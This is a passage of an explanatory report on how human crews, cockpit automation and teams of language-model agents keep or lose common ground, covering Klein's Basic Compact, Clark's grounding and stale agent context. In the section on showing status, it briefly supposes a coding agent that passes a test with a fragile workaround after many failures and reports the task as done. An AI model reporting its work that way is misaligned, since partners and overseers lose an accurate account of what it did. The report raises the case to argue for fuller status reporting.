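# Common ground and mutual predictability among AI agents acting jointly

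## Joint activity among AI agents: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. Developers often set several agents to work on the same thing, such as one program or one cluster of servers. Each agent then acts on beliefs about what the others know, intend and have already done, and any of those beliefs can be false or out of date. An agent "believes" something here only in the sense that it treats the information as true when it chooses an action. Human crews face the same problem, which researchers studied long before language models existed. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, the cognitive systems engineer David Woods and their colleagues, who applied research on conversation to teams of people and then to machines.

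### A convoy of two cars

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) uses a story about two drivers to explain what partners owe each other. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so Bob plans to follow her. Suppose a third person arranges this and tells Alice that Bob will be behind her, but Bob never learns whether she agreed. When Alice turns down several side streets, Bob infers that she is lost and drives off on his own, and Alice circles back to look for him. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows his way and leaves him. In both cases, the drivers can see each other's cars but misjudge what the other driver knows and intends.

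Klein and colleagues simplified the convoy example from *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991). In an earlier version, from *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), both drivers intend to make the trip and each knows that the other intends it, but the convoy can still fail. If the leader privately realises that he does not know where the follower lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Even if that never happens, the follower may suspect it after an odd turn. A follower with engine trouble may also hesitate to pull over, in case the leader takes the stop to mean that the follower knows the way from there. The paper's remedy, a duty to tell the partner on finding that the goal has been reached or cannot be, became part of the formal theory of joint intentions.

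Klein and colleagues define joint activity by two criteria. The parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend significantly on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves at the end do not meet the second criterion, because they are working in parallel. Some of what developers call multi-agent work is also parallel, as when several agents search different sources and another combines their findings.

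Agents can also depend on each other without intending to work together. Drivers in ordinary traffic, for example, affect each other at every junction. Cohen and Levesque do not consider this teamwork, but Klein and colleagues treat it as coordination based on a tacit agreement to follow the rules of the road. Two AI agents that different people have started on the same files are in a similar position, except that they may not know about each other.

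Researchers also disagree about whether a program can intend anything. Klein and colleagues report William Clancey's objection that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness, enough to have a project of one's own. He would call software agents "assistants". Klein and colleagues still use "teamwork" and "collaboration" because the concepts may help designers build automation that surprises its users less. For similar practical purposes, an AI agent can count as intending to work with others when its instructions give it a shared task and it acts on them.

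Alice and Bob lacked the agreement, usually tacit, that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Each party to it agrees to support the coordination as well as do their own share of the work. They commit to relaxing some short-term goals, acknowledging signals, repairing misunderstandings and telling the others before dropping out. Under the compact, Alice would have driven more slowly and passed up a shorter route that was hard to follow. The parties have to keep renewing the compact, and it can be weak. Some teams that cannot sustain a strong one deliberately simplify their plans.

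Under the compact, the parties also commit to mutual predictability, which Klein and colleagues call "interpredictability". Each party can predict the others' actions well enough to plan its own, and acts so that they can predict it. They predict what a partner will do next, how long the partner will take, and how hard the partner's job is. Shared routines help because they make silence informative. If a colleague who saw smoke would always raise the alarm, the absence of an alarm is evidence that there is no smoke.

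Predictions fail when conditions change, and the partners then need directability, the ability of one party to change what another is doing. For example, Bob could flash his headlights to make Alice slow down.

### Common ground and grounding

Klein and colleagues consider common ground perhaps the most important basis for predicting a partner. Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, together with the continuing process of testing and repairing them. Following the psychologist Herbert Clark, they divide it into three parts, each of which has a rough counterpart among AI agents:

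- What the parties bring with them. This includes general knowledge, the conventions of the task, and what they know about each other's training and habits. Coding agents bring their instructions, the conventions of the project and whatever their training has in common.
- Public events so far. These are the things the parties have done together up to now, including options that they have closed off for good. Agents can find them in messages or in the history of changes to the files.
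- The current state of the activity, like the pieces on a chessboard. For agents it is the files or servers as they stand, which an agent sees only when it looks.

The knowledge that the parties need in common is mostly about the team: who has which role, what each can do, what each is trying to achieve, and who is tired or short of time. Their other knowledge can differ. A surgical team, for example, has both a surgeon and an anaesthetist largely because they know different things.

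Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common ground* of *Using Language*, adds that nobody has direct access to common ground. Each person acts on an individual belief about what the others share, and two such beliefs can differ without anyone noticing. In his example he and his son look at a shell on a beach. He takes it for a snail shell and assumes that his son does too; the son takes it for a conch and assumes the same of his father. Both would say that they agree. The mistake comes out only later, when the father mentions "the snail shell" and the son asks which snail shell he means. Clark therefore thinks that people look for a shared basis, an event or scene that each of them perceives and can assume the others perceive, such as an explicit agreement. (Logicians idealise the result as common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.)

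Grounding is the process by which partners add something new to their common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide a contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, a speaker asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She asks "have a car?", the speaker says yes, and she then answers no. The speaker utters the question at the start but succeeds in asking it only once she has understood it.

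The speaker and listener stop working to establish understanding when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. People usually look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a fitting reply or unbroken attention, and not just the absence of a complaint. Clark and Brennan also distinguish four states of an utterance: the listener did not notice it, noticed it but did not hear it correctly, heard it but did not understand it, or understood it.

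### How language-model agents work together

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the agent's context, the text that the model receives as input at the next step. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe several such agents running at once. Each agent has a private context that every step adds to. The agents share access to files, databases and servers outside these contexts, which they can observe or change only through tool calls. So an agent learns what another has read or decided only if a message or a change in the shared environment conveys it.

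Anthropic offers an experimental version of such a team in its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, one session acts as team lead, starts the others and assigns work. Each teammate has its own context window. Teammates claim items from a shared task list, where a file lock stops two of them from taking the same item, and they message one another through mailbox files on disk. Not every system has a coordinator. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists peer-to-peer designs, hierarchies and mixtures.

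Claude Code reports a message in such a mailbox as sent once it has been written to the recipient's file. The recipient may not have noticed the message at all, which is the lowest grade on Clark and Brennan's scale. An agent that treats "sent" as "understood" has therefore skipped the acceptance phase.

The agents also do not wait for each other, which fits badly with how developers built them. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) notes that language-model agents were built for sequences and trained on turn-based interaction. The system it proposes, AsyncLLM, lets several copies of the same model share working memory and see one another's progress as it happens. Agents that rely on mailboxes and files know about each other's progress only as of the last time they checked.

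### Why an agent's picture of the others ages

Yang and colleagues blame the difference in speed between reasoning and tool calls. A model may reason for seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds, so other agents can change the shared files several times while one agent is reasoning. In their example, agent A reads a module and begins to write code that calls its function f_A. Meanwhile, agent B renames the function func_A. Both agents do their own tasks correctly, but the program breaks because A's code uses the old name. Messages can also arrive too late. For example, if A announces a plan and B sends a correction, agent C may start on the original plan before the correction reaches it.

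These are made-up examples from a position paper, but users of real systems describe similar problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) categorizes them as "state inconsistency", which includes agents working from different versions of the same state. One practitioner reported that a framework failed to combine updates from agents running in parallel, so some of their contributions were missing at the end.

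A stale belief is a belief that was true when the agent formed it and that later events have made false. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition for things an agent has read. Let oᵢ be what the agent saw when it read a resource R at step i, let Cⱼ be its context at a later step j, and let readⱼ(R) be what a new reading would return at that step. Then

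stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R).

This means the old observation is still in the context but no longer matches the world. The definition is strict because it counts even changes that don't affect the task. Lyu and colleagues expect most changes to be harmless in this way, such as a new line in a log file that the agent happened to scan.

Liu and colleagues also tested what models do with stale readings. In 40 question-answering tasks, the test software let an agent read an altered version of a document and then immediately restored the original, so the agent's context held the altered sentence while the file held the correct one. Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 recovered the right answer in 20 tasks, GLM 5.2 in 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24. All three scored 40 when nobody altered the files. A bare notice that the file had changed raised the counts to 26, 23 and 31. Each task involved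 a single agent and a change the testers had arranged, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice. The results suggest that recent models readily keep using an old reading, even after a warning.

An agent can reread a file but has no comparable way to read a partner's intention, and Lyu and colleagues measured a case in which the outcome depended on this. Two agents worked on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs and supervises programs across many servers. A faulty update had left several services on a wrong software version, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of these services, called geo, on whatever version geo was running. A drew up its list of faulty services before the trial copy existed. B read geo's version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired geo at 8.2 seconds.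 Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left on the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release. If either agent had started after the other finished, the copy would have ended up on the right version.

At 6.1 seconds B's belief about geo was still true, so checking again just before acting would only have confirmed it. B didn't know that A was about to replace the version B was copying. A's closing check did list the new copy, but A judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix.

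### Controllers and process models

Control engineering can describe such cases. A controller is whatever chooses actions to keep a process in a desired state, such as a thermostat, a pilot or an AI agent that repairs a cluster. It bases its choices on its process model, an internal picture of the process's state and how the process will respond. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent is what Lyu and colleagues call the agent's view, the accumulated results of everything it has read. After reading a value, an agent keeps reasoning from it until it reads the value again or receives a message about the change. A lone controller needs to model only the process and the outside disturbances that affect it. When a second controller acts on the same process, the first also needs to model that controller, because the second controller's next action may change something the first is about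 to rely on.

This added piece is a partner model, an agent's representation of another agent's state, knowledge, intentions and next actions. What must it contain to keep the agents from acting on false or stale beliefs? One option is to separate the work so that agents need as little of the model as possible. Anthropic recommends teams where teammates can operate independently, and advises against them for edits to the same file and for work with many dependencies. This is sensible, but separating the work is harder than it looks. In the Kubernetes case, A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, but they still collided because B's work depended on something A was changing.

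An agent also cannot carry a copy of everything its partners know. Klein and colleagues reject that aim even for people. Common ground kept eroding in the incidents they studied, and they consider it normal for a team to constantly detect and repair these losses rather than try to write down every assumption. A usable model of a partner has to be selective, and it is hard to tell which facts about the partner are worth the effort of keeping up to date.

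## How human crews and cockpit automation lose common ground

Klein and colleagues repeatedly found the same kind of misunderstanding in the incidents they studied, and named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One partner is wrong about what the other knows, and nothing the other does corrects the mistake until it causes trouble.

### How the breakdown works

Their main example is a conference talk. Gary (apparently Klein himself) had given a presentation in Scotland, and an audience member asked him to repeat it in Vienna. He had another engagement, so his colleague Dave agreed to go. Dave had no time to prepare a talk, but Gary assured him he could use the Scottish one unchanged. Gary asked Veronica, his production associate, to give Dave the Scotland presentation, and she sent him the file.

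The day before the trip, Gary was surprised to find Dave still pulling materials together. Dave said he had received the presentation, but it had big gaps. As they went through it slide by slide, Gary asked where the exercise materials were, but Dave knew nothing about any exercise. Gary had understood "presentation" to mean everything he had used in Scotland, including a text file of handouts, while Veronica had understood it to mean just the slides.

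Klein and colleagues reduce this to a sequence:

1. A believes that B knows something, X.
2. B doesn't know X, and doesn't know that he should.
3. So B doesn't ask about X.
4. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B knows X.

From then on, A interprets what B says and does on the assumption that B knows X. A explains away whatever doesn't fit, and each explanation makes A's picture of B less accurate. This continues until a "coordination surprise", an event that makes no sense given what A believes. Gary's surprise came a day before the misunderstanding would have mattered, but people often discover theirs only after an accident. Even then, according to Klein and colleagues, they usually think first that the partner must be stupid or crazy.

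When partners know they lack a shared understanding, they can ask each other questions. In the breakdown, A doesn't see the need to ask because A has a false belief about B.

A's mistake is to treat silence as evidence when it isn't. Let K mean that B knows X, and S that B stays silent about it. By Bayes' rule,

P(K | S) / P(not K | S) = [P(K) / P(not K)] × [P(S | K) / P(S | not K)].

If B would always ask when he lacked X, P(S | not K) is close to zero and his silence is strong evidence that he knows X, as with the colleague who would always report smoke. But if B doesn't realize he should know X, he is silent whether or not he knows it, so the last ratio is one and A should be no more confident than before. So A has to estimate both whether B knows X and whether B would notice if he didn't.

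### The joint action ladder

Klein and colleagues trace the error to a misuse of what Herbert Clark calls the joint action ladder. For a message to move joint work forward, the recipient has to climb four rungs. The first three correspond to Clark and Brennan's grades of noticing, hearing and understanding, and the ladder adds action:

- **Attend** to the message. An email may never reach him because a virus has disabled his mail system.
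- **Perceive** its contents. He may have hundreds of emails waiting, and open this one only to see what it is about.
- **Understand** it.
- **Act** on it, which includes telling the sender how far he got, for instance that he has the message but can't open the attachment.

Clark observes that reaching a higher rung is evidence of having reached the lower ones. Someone who answers a proposal for a phone call by offering a time has evidently received the proposal and read it. Inferring downward is usually safe, but inferring upward is risky, because a sender who knows only that a message went out can't conclude that anyone read it, and someone who read it may still have misunderstood it.

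Inferring downward can also fail, as the Vienna case shows. Veronica acted on Gary's request, so she had certainly read it, but she understood it differently from how he meant it. Her action would have been good evidence of understanding only if a misunderstanding would have led her to do something that looked different to Gary. Gary heard only that Dave had received the presentation, which was true on either meaning of the word.

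Nobody can check every rung for every message. Klein and colleagues accept that people have to assume most messages got through, or they would never get anything done, and then watch for signs that the assumption was wrong.

### Why teams lose common ground

Klein and colleagues give six reasons:

- The members have little experience of working together.
- They have access to different data.
- The leader has given directives without a clear rationale.
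- They don't know about differences in "stance", for example that one of them has a heavier workload or competing priorities.
- They unexpectedly lose communication, or lack the skill to repair the disruption.
- They fail to monitor whether others have confirmed messages, and become confused about who knows what.

The last of these reasons produces the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Klein and colleagues single it out as frequent but give no counts. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and distance may make them harder to see. In a paper on teams spread over several locations, Cramton (2001) quotes field researchers who saw a decision in one country provoke an unexpected reaction in another.

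A related breakdown occurs when a partner silently drops out and the others still believe the Basic Compact is in force. How soon they notice depends on how closely their actions are linked to that partner's. A relay runner's refusal to take the baton is obvious at once. In American football, a lapse between the centre and the quarterback, who handle the ball together on most plays, is likely to show sooner than one between two linemen on opposite sides.

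### Two flights

The first flight took place in a simulator, where researchers studying how airline crews make decisions added a fuel leak in one wing to an otherwise standard scenario. They had modelled the leak on a real event, but such leaks are rare, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that if fuel was escaping, the wing would be getting lighter and the aircraft would handle differently. To test this, he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

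Afterwards the researchers showed the crew a video of the flight. When the captain and the flight engineer heard the first officer say "No", they thought the mistake was his. The first officer asked to see it again and blamed the captain's question. He said the aircraft had been handling badly, and keeping it level had taken so much of his attention that he had lost track of the discussion. He assumed that the other two already knew about the leak. He said "No" because he was managing to keep the aircraft level and so didn't think he was having trouble. In his view, the captain should have asked whether the aircraft was out of balance.

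The captain knew why the imbalance mattered, but only the first officer could feel it. The captain wrongly assumed that the first officer understood the purpose of the question, and the first officer wrongly assumed that the captain no longer needed the information. The reply reassured the captain because it would have been the same if the wings had been in balance.

The other flight, from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, was real, and Klein and colleagues take it from earlier research on airline operations. After take-off, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms that might endanger the aircraft. He agreed a new route with the captain, explained the weather to him and got approval from the air traffic control centre then handling the flight. He was responsible for about 30 other aircraft, so he considered the matter closed and turned to them.

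When the flight passed to the next control centre, the controller there rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controller knew about the storms. But the controller was focused on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast and lacked complete weather data for the captain's area. The old route trapped the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled, waiting for a gap. When fuel ran low, the crew flew through the weather to Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

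| | Knew the storms threatened the old route | Knew the aircraft was back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Yes | No |
| Captain | Yes | Yes |
| Second controller | No | Yes |

The dispatcher still believed the aircraft was on the new route, as it had been when he turned to other work, and a message about the reversal would have corrected him. An update on the route wouldn't have helped the captain, who had wrongly believed from the start that the controller had taken the storms into account. Only the captain knew about both the storms and the reversal, but because of that belief he had no reason to mention the storms to the controller. Everyone had communicated with someone, and the controllers had formally approved each change.

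### Automation that drops an instruction

Klein and colleagues argue that common ground also breaks down between people and machines. Their example comes from *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000), in which pilots flew full missions in a simulation of the Airbus A-320, one of the most automated airliners of the time.

A pilot preparing to land receives clearance for runway 24L, with altitude limits for several points on the way down, and programs all of this into the flight computer. Then an equipment failure forces a change to the parallel runway, 24R. The pilot enters the new runway, and the computer confirms the change. It also deletes the altitude limits, which still apply. Two indications vanish from the display, and this is the only sign of the deletion. Unless the pilot notices and intervenes, the aircraft breaks the limits as it descends.

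Klein and colleagues report that 4 of 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what the automation had done. Another 12 noticed at some point but couldn't recover before the aircraft exceeded the limits. The remaining two recovered in time.

The steps are the same as in the Vienna case. The pilot believes that the computer has the limits, but they are missing, and the computer can't detect this, so it doesn't prompt the pilot for them. The confirmation of the runway change is accurate, but a pilot can easily take it to cover the whole clearance. That would be a reasonable assumption with a human co-pilot, since both would know that the switch didn't affect the altitudes. People often predict what a co-worker will do by imagining what they would do themselves, and Klein and colleagues warn that this shortcut usually isn't available with machines.

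Sarter and Woods conclude that pilots of these advanced aircraft still make mode errors, in which they act on a mistaken idea of what the automation is doing. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the newer systems did more on their own and their functions were more tightly connected. Sarter and Woods treat this as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines rather than simply a pilot problem.

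Pilots' knowledge of the automation is also uneven. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly (*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*). Depending on the event, between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation. So a pilot's partner model of the automation can be right about one function and wrong about another, and a pilot whose model has often been right may be overconfident about the next surprise.

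A crew described a similar problem on a real approach to Los Angeles, in an incident report published by NASA. The flight computer would not load the arrival route until the crew had selected a runway. But the control centre that cleared them to descend didn't assign runways, and the unit that assigned them often announced changes late, so crews had to guess which runway to enter. A controller remarked that this aircraft seemed to be heading for runway 25R and questioned the crew. While they were correcting the computer, he directed them towards 24R. He could see where the aircraft was going without knowing what the crew had typed.

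### Reporting back and stating the intent

One remedy is for the recipient to acknowledge the message and also report what she understood and did. Veronica might have told Gary that she had sent Dave the file named "Scotland", and Gary might then have asked about the handouts. Klein and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it would have worked. Veronica would probably have given that much detail only if she had wondered whether to send the text file too, and then she would have asked.

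This objection is strong against voluntary reports but weaker against a fixed rule, which would have required Veronica to list what she sent whether or not she had doubts. Gary would still have had to notice what was missing from the list.

Klein and colleagues open their paper with a short exchange between two anaesthetists that corrected a misunderstanding. During brain surgery, the junior anaesthetist treated a sudden drop in the patient's heart rate and paged his senior. The treatment overshot, and the heart was beating too fast when the senior came in. He looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning fast. The junior answered that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", meaning slow. The senior now knew that the fast rate was not the original problem, and the two could look for the cause of the slow one. He could be corrected without having to suspect a misunderstanding,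 because he said aloud what he thought he was seeing to someone who knew better. The exchange could be this short because both understood the terms and knew that in this operation a slow heart was worse than a fast one.

In the Vienna case, Klein and colleagues think Gary should have explained the intent behind his request, which was for Dave to run the same programme in Vienna that Gary had run in Scotland. Veronica could then have asked herself what Dave would need, and might have thought of the handouts. Stating the intent addresses the second step of the breakdown, where B doesn't know that he should know X, because knowing the purpose gives B a way to discover gaps that A never thought to mention.

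The same remedy, explaining the reason behind a question or instruction, fits both flights. If the captain had said that he was trying to find out whether the leak was real, the first officer would probably have described the imbalance. If the second controller had received the reason for the Miami reroute along with the route, he could have weighed it before rejecting the change. Both judgements rely on hindsight, and Klein and colleagues don't test the remedy. People would also have to explain themselves when they are least likely to see the need. Gary, for example, was careless with the word "presentation" because its meaning seemed obvious to him.

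Communicating more can also cause errors. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which air traffic controllers asked pilots for information in the middle of a checklist, and the pilots then left out critical steps. But they warn that a breakdown is more likely when partners signal less to save effort. A sender therefore has to judge which assumptions to state and whether the partner can safely be interrupted.

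### Evidence from larger numbers of teams

Case studies can show how a breakdown develops, but not how often breakdowns happen. Researchers choose incidents because something went wrong, and no one counted the flights on which a captain correctly assumed that the controller knew about the weather. The simulator study gives a rate, but only for 18 pilots and one awkward feature of one aircraft.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, covering 3,738 groups and about 18,000 people. Team cognition is the way a team's members organise and distribute the knowledge that matters to their work. It has two main kinds. In one, the members have similar or accurate pictures of the task and the team. In the other, which psychologists call transactive memory, they have different knowledge and are aware of who knows what.

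The table gives ρ, the average correlation across studies after correction for measurement error. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Correlation with | All team cognition | Similar or accurate pictures | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team behaviour, such as planning and coordinating | .43 | .29 | .62 |
| Performance, all measures | .38 | .32 | .44 |
| Performance, objective measures | .31 | .26 | .42 |
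| Performance, subjective ratings | .44 | .42 | .50 |

A correlation of .38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in performance between teams. Some of that overlaps with other qualities of good teams, so DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also ran a regression. Cohesion and team behaviour together explained 11.6% of the variation, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, list a similar correlation of .42 between information sharing and performance.

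These figures don't show that better team cognition causes better performance. Teams that work well together also learn more about each other, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect influence in both directions. Many of the measures are questionnaires. One study assessed knowledge of who knows what by asking members three questions, each on a five-point scale. For this kind of cognition, the correlation with team behaviour was .78 in non-experimental studies and .49 in experiments, so the highest values in the table deserve some caution.

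In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, an update with newer studies, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) confirmed that team cognition goes with better teamwork and better results. But having similar or accurate mental pictures now had a stronger relationship with performance than knowing who knows what, which kept its earlier lead only for team behaviour. Designers would be rash to conclude from this that partners need only one of these kinds of knowledge.

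The measures also capture fairly stable knowledge, such as who is the expert on what. A crew could score well on such a scale and still be wrong, as the Dallas captain was, about what one controller knew at one moment. Niler and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, found that such stable knowledge matters most for performance when a team's composition, leadership, structure or technology offers few substitutes for it.

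## The ten challenges for team players, applied to AI agents

Klein and colleagues used their account of human teams to work out what a machine would need to be a good partner. In a shorter article, also from 2004, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich presented the result as ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Their analysis was conceptual and drew on incidents, earlier studies and theory. They did not test the list or measure which challenges matter most. They focused on automation that works with people, such as flight computers and robots, and dealt only briefly with software agents that work with one another.

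The middle column below summarises what each challenge requires of an agent. The right-hand column applies each challenge to two AI agents, and these applications are this report's, not the original paper's.

| Challenge | What the 2004 article asks | What it would require of one AI agent towards another |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Accept the joint goals and one's own role, help maintain common ground, and signal when unable or unwilling to take part | Confirm the shared task at the start, and tell the partner before stopping or on failing |
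| 2. Adequate models | Model the others' intentions and actions in relation to the state of the work | Keep track of the partner's goal, progress and obstacles, and of when each piece of information arrived |
| 3. Mutual predictability | Be reasonably predictable, and reasonably able to predict others | Keep to announced plans or announce the change, and plan around the partner's next action |
| 4. Directability | Let others adjust one's behaviour as conditions change | Act on an authorised partner's request to pause or change course |
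| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Make one's targets, state, capacities and upcoming actions obvious | Publish what it is working on, what it will change next and what it has not checked |
| 6. Interpreting signals | Observe signals of others' status and intentions, and build models from them | Work out what a partner's messages, edits and silences imply, and ask when the answer is unclear |
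| 7. Goal negotiation | Convey current and possible goals, and revise them when the situation changes | Propose a new division of work when the old one fails |
| 8. Collaborative approach | Treat plans as tentative and open to negotiation | Check a plan with partners again before steps that are hard to undo |
| 9. Attention management | Direct others to the most important changes without swamping them | Send what affects the partner's next steps, early enough to be of use |
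| 10. Cost control | Keep the costs of coordination down | Spend tokens and waiting time where a false belief would cost more |

Challenges 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10 bear most directly on what an agent must represent about its partners.

### What one agent must know about another

An agent with an adequate model of its teammates could tell, for example, whether they are having trouble, whether they are following a standard path, what has blocked them, and how they have adapted when the plan was disrupted. It could not learn any of this from a description of their roles. Suppose that agent A is rewriting a module while agent B writes tests for it. B can tell from A's role that A will edit the module, but it also needs to know whether A has finished the function B is about to test, and whether A has hit an error and changed the design. This knowledge goes out of date within minutes, whereas studies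 of team cognition mostly measured lasting knowledge of who is good at what.

The article also includes the general principle that every participant in a complex system forms a model of the other participants (here called the partner model) and a model of the process they control (the process model). B's model of A must also include what A knows. If B wrongly assumes that A has read about a change, B will probably mispredict A's next action.

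B has to build this model from signals. Klein and colleagues wanted agents to understand what pauses and rapid pacing mean, since people use them to judge how a colleague is getting on. Few agents at the time could read such signals. An AI agent's pause is even harder to read, because the agent may be reasoning, a tool may be slow, or the session may have ended. A shared routine would help here too. For example, each agent could post a short update at fixed intervals while it is working, so that a missing update suggests something has gone wrong.

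### Showing status and intentions

Pilots of highly automated airliners often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues conclude that a machine has to make its targets, changes and upcoming actions visible. They argue that people need a model of the machine as a participant in the work, so they reject the advice, sometimes given to developers, that people should barely notice good automation.

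A log of an AI agent's tool calls shows what the agent has done. The agent's reasons and next step appear only if it writes them down, and a partner most needs to know the next step before the action has left any trace.

Limits are harder to reveal. In one kind of aviation incident, ice builds up on a wing and the automation compensates without any visible sign. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limit, and then have to take over suddenly. In a good human crew, the person flying would have mentioned the growing effort. An AI agent's report can hide difficulty in a similar way. A coding agent might fail a test many times, pass it with a fragile workaround, and report the task as done. The agent may be unable to judge how fragile the workaround is, but it can report the number of failed attempts so that its partner can draw its own conclusion.

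### Attention and coordination costs

Designers usually try to solve the icing problem with an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a threshold. According to Klein and colleagues, alarms with fixed thresholds go off either too early and too often or too late. Practitioners usually remove warnings that sound whenever the automation is active. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with signals felt on the skin, which kept people aware of what the automation was doing without distracting them from other tasks.

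A language-model agent of the kind described earlier has no such background channel. Whatever it learns about a partner enters the same context as its own task and stays there as input for later steps. So a sender has to be selective, and must also consider timing. Controllers at the Johnson Space Center listened to a colleague's voice channel before contacting her, to judge whether she could be interrupted. An AI agent could read a partner's log for a similar purpose, mainly to find out whether a message could still arrive before the action it concerns.

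Putting the information where everyone can see it does not solve the problem either. The US Department of Defense tried to give command posts a "common operating picture", a single map showing everything on the battlefield. During one exercise, a brigade commander heard about a critical event on his radio and saw it appear on the large display. He could not tell whether a particular staff member had noticed it, so he radioed that person to point it out. Klein and colleagues argue that the display had removed the feedback he would have received by passing on the information directly.

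A shared task list for AI agents has the same weakness. Agents do have one advantage, because the software that runs an agent can record exactly which text entered its context, so it could confirm that a partner had loaded an entry on the list. This check would roughly cover the lower rungs of the joint action ladder, but the partner might still misunderstand the entry or fail to act on it.

Coordination costs are the time and effort that partners spend on signalling, monitoring one another and making themselves predictable. An email receipt, for example, takes each person five or ten seconds. The Basic Compact commits partners to make this effort and also to keep it small. For AI agents, coordination costs include tokens, running time and context space, and they rise quickly with team size. If each of ten agents kept a model of every other, the team would have 90 models to keep up to date.

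Klein and colleagues mention work by Eric Horvitz on software that weighs the expected benefit of interrupting a user against the cost. A simplified version for two agents is to send an update when

p × L > c_s + c_r,

where p is the probability that the partner will otherwise act on a false belief, L is the resulting loss, and c_s and c_r are the costs to the sender and the receiver. This assumes that the message arrives in time and that the partner understands it.

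The weak point is p, because the sender has to estimate it from its own partner model. Gary, who asked for "the presentation" to go to Vienna, would have put p close to zero and sent no explanation. Such a rule can save effort on routine matters, but where L is large, partners also need some fixed checks that happen whether or not the sender suspects a misunderstanding.

### Adaptability and predictability

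The more freely an agent can adapt, the harder it is for partners to predict. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see, but hesitate to trust complex agents. Adapting to the partner does not necessarily help. If a system keeps adjusting to its operator's working style, the operator may hesitate to adapt in return, since the system's behaviour might change again.

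Two AI agents could both run into this problem at once. Suppose A's code expects dates in one format and B's code supplies another. Both agents notice the mismatch, and each switches to the other's format. Each change is sensible given what the agent saw, but the formats still do not match.

One answer is to restrict adaptation where partners most need to rely on each other. Klein and colleagues describe policies, explicit limits on behaviour enforced by software outside the agent. People can change a policy while the system is running, and a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. The file lock on Claude Code's shared task list works similarly. A teammate can rely on it without having to predict how another agent will reason.

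Policies make an agent less flexible wherever they apply. Researchers have therefore built systems that adjust the policies automatically as circumstances change, but partners then have to predict the adjustments, and the component that makes them may have its own limits.

Skilled human teams also become predictable through the habits and private signals they develop by working together for a long time, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures instead. Many teams of AI agents are more like these bureaucracies, because a new session has no experience of its partners unless it loads a record of earlier work. Written conventions are therefore likely to matter more to them than to an experienced human crew.

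### Coactive design

A designer who accepts all ten challenges must still decide which facts the agents should share in a particular task. Designers commonly start with how autonomous each machine should be, often using a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that such levels give designers little guidance about teamwork. In their example, a designer lets a computer select an action without waiting for a person's request. This makes the computer more autonomous, but the person no longer sees the options and loses a chance to direct the choice.

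*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts instead from how the parties depend on each other in their work. It defines capacity as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an entity needs to perform an activity competently on its own. An entity that lacks some of these is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships the parties use to manage these dependencies.

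Work cannot go ahead unless its hard dependencies are met, while soft dependencies are optional but can improve it. A colleague who mentions that he is running late, or that it has started to rain, is responding to a soft dependency. Johnson and colleagues suspect, from their own observations, that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates the great ones from the good.

From the relationships that a designer chooses to support, they derive three kinds of requirement:

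- **Observability.** Each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible, and can observe and interpret the signals of others.
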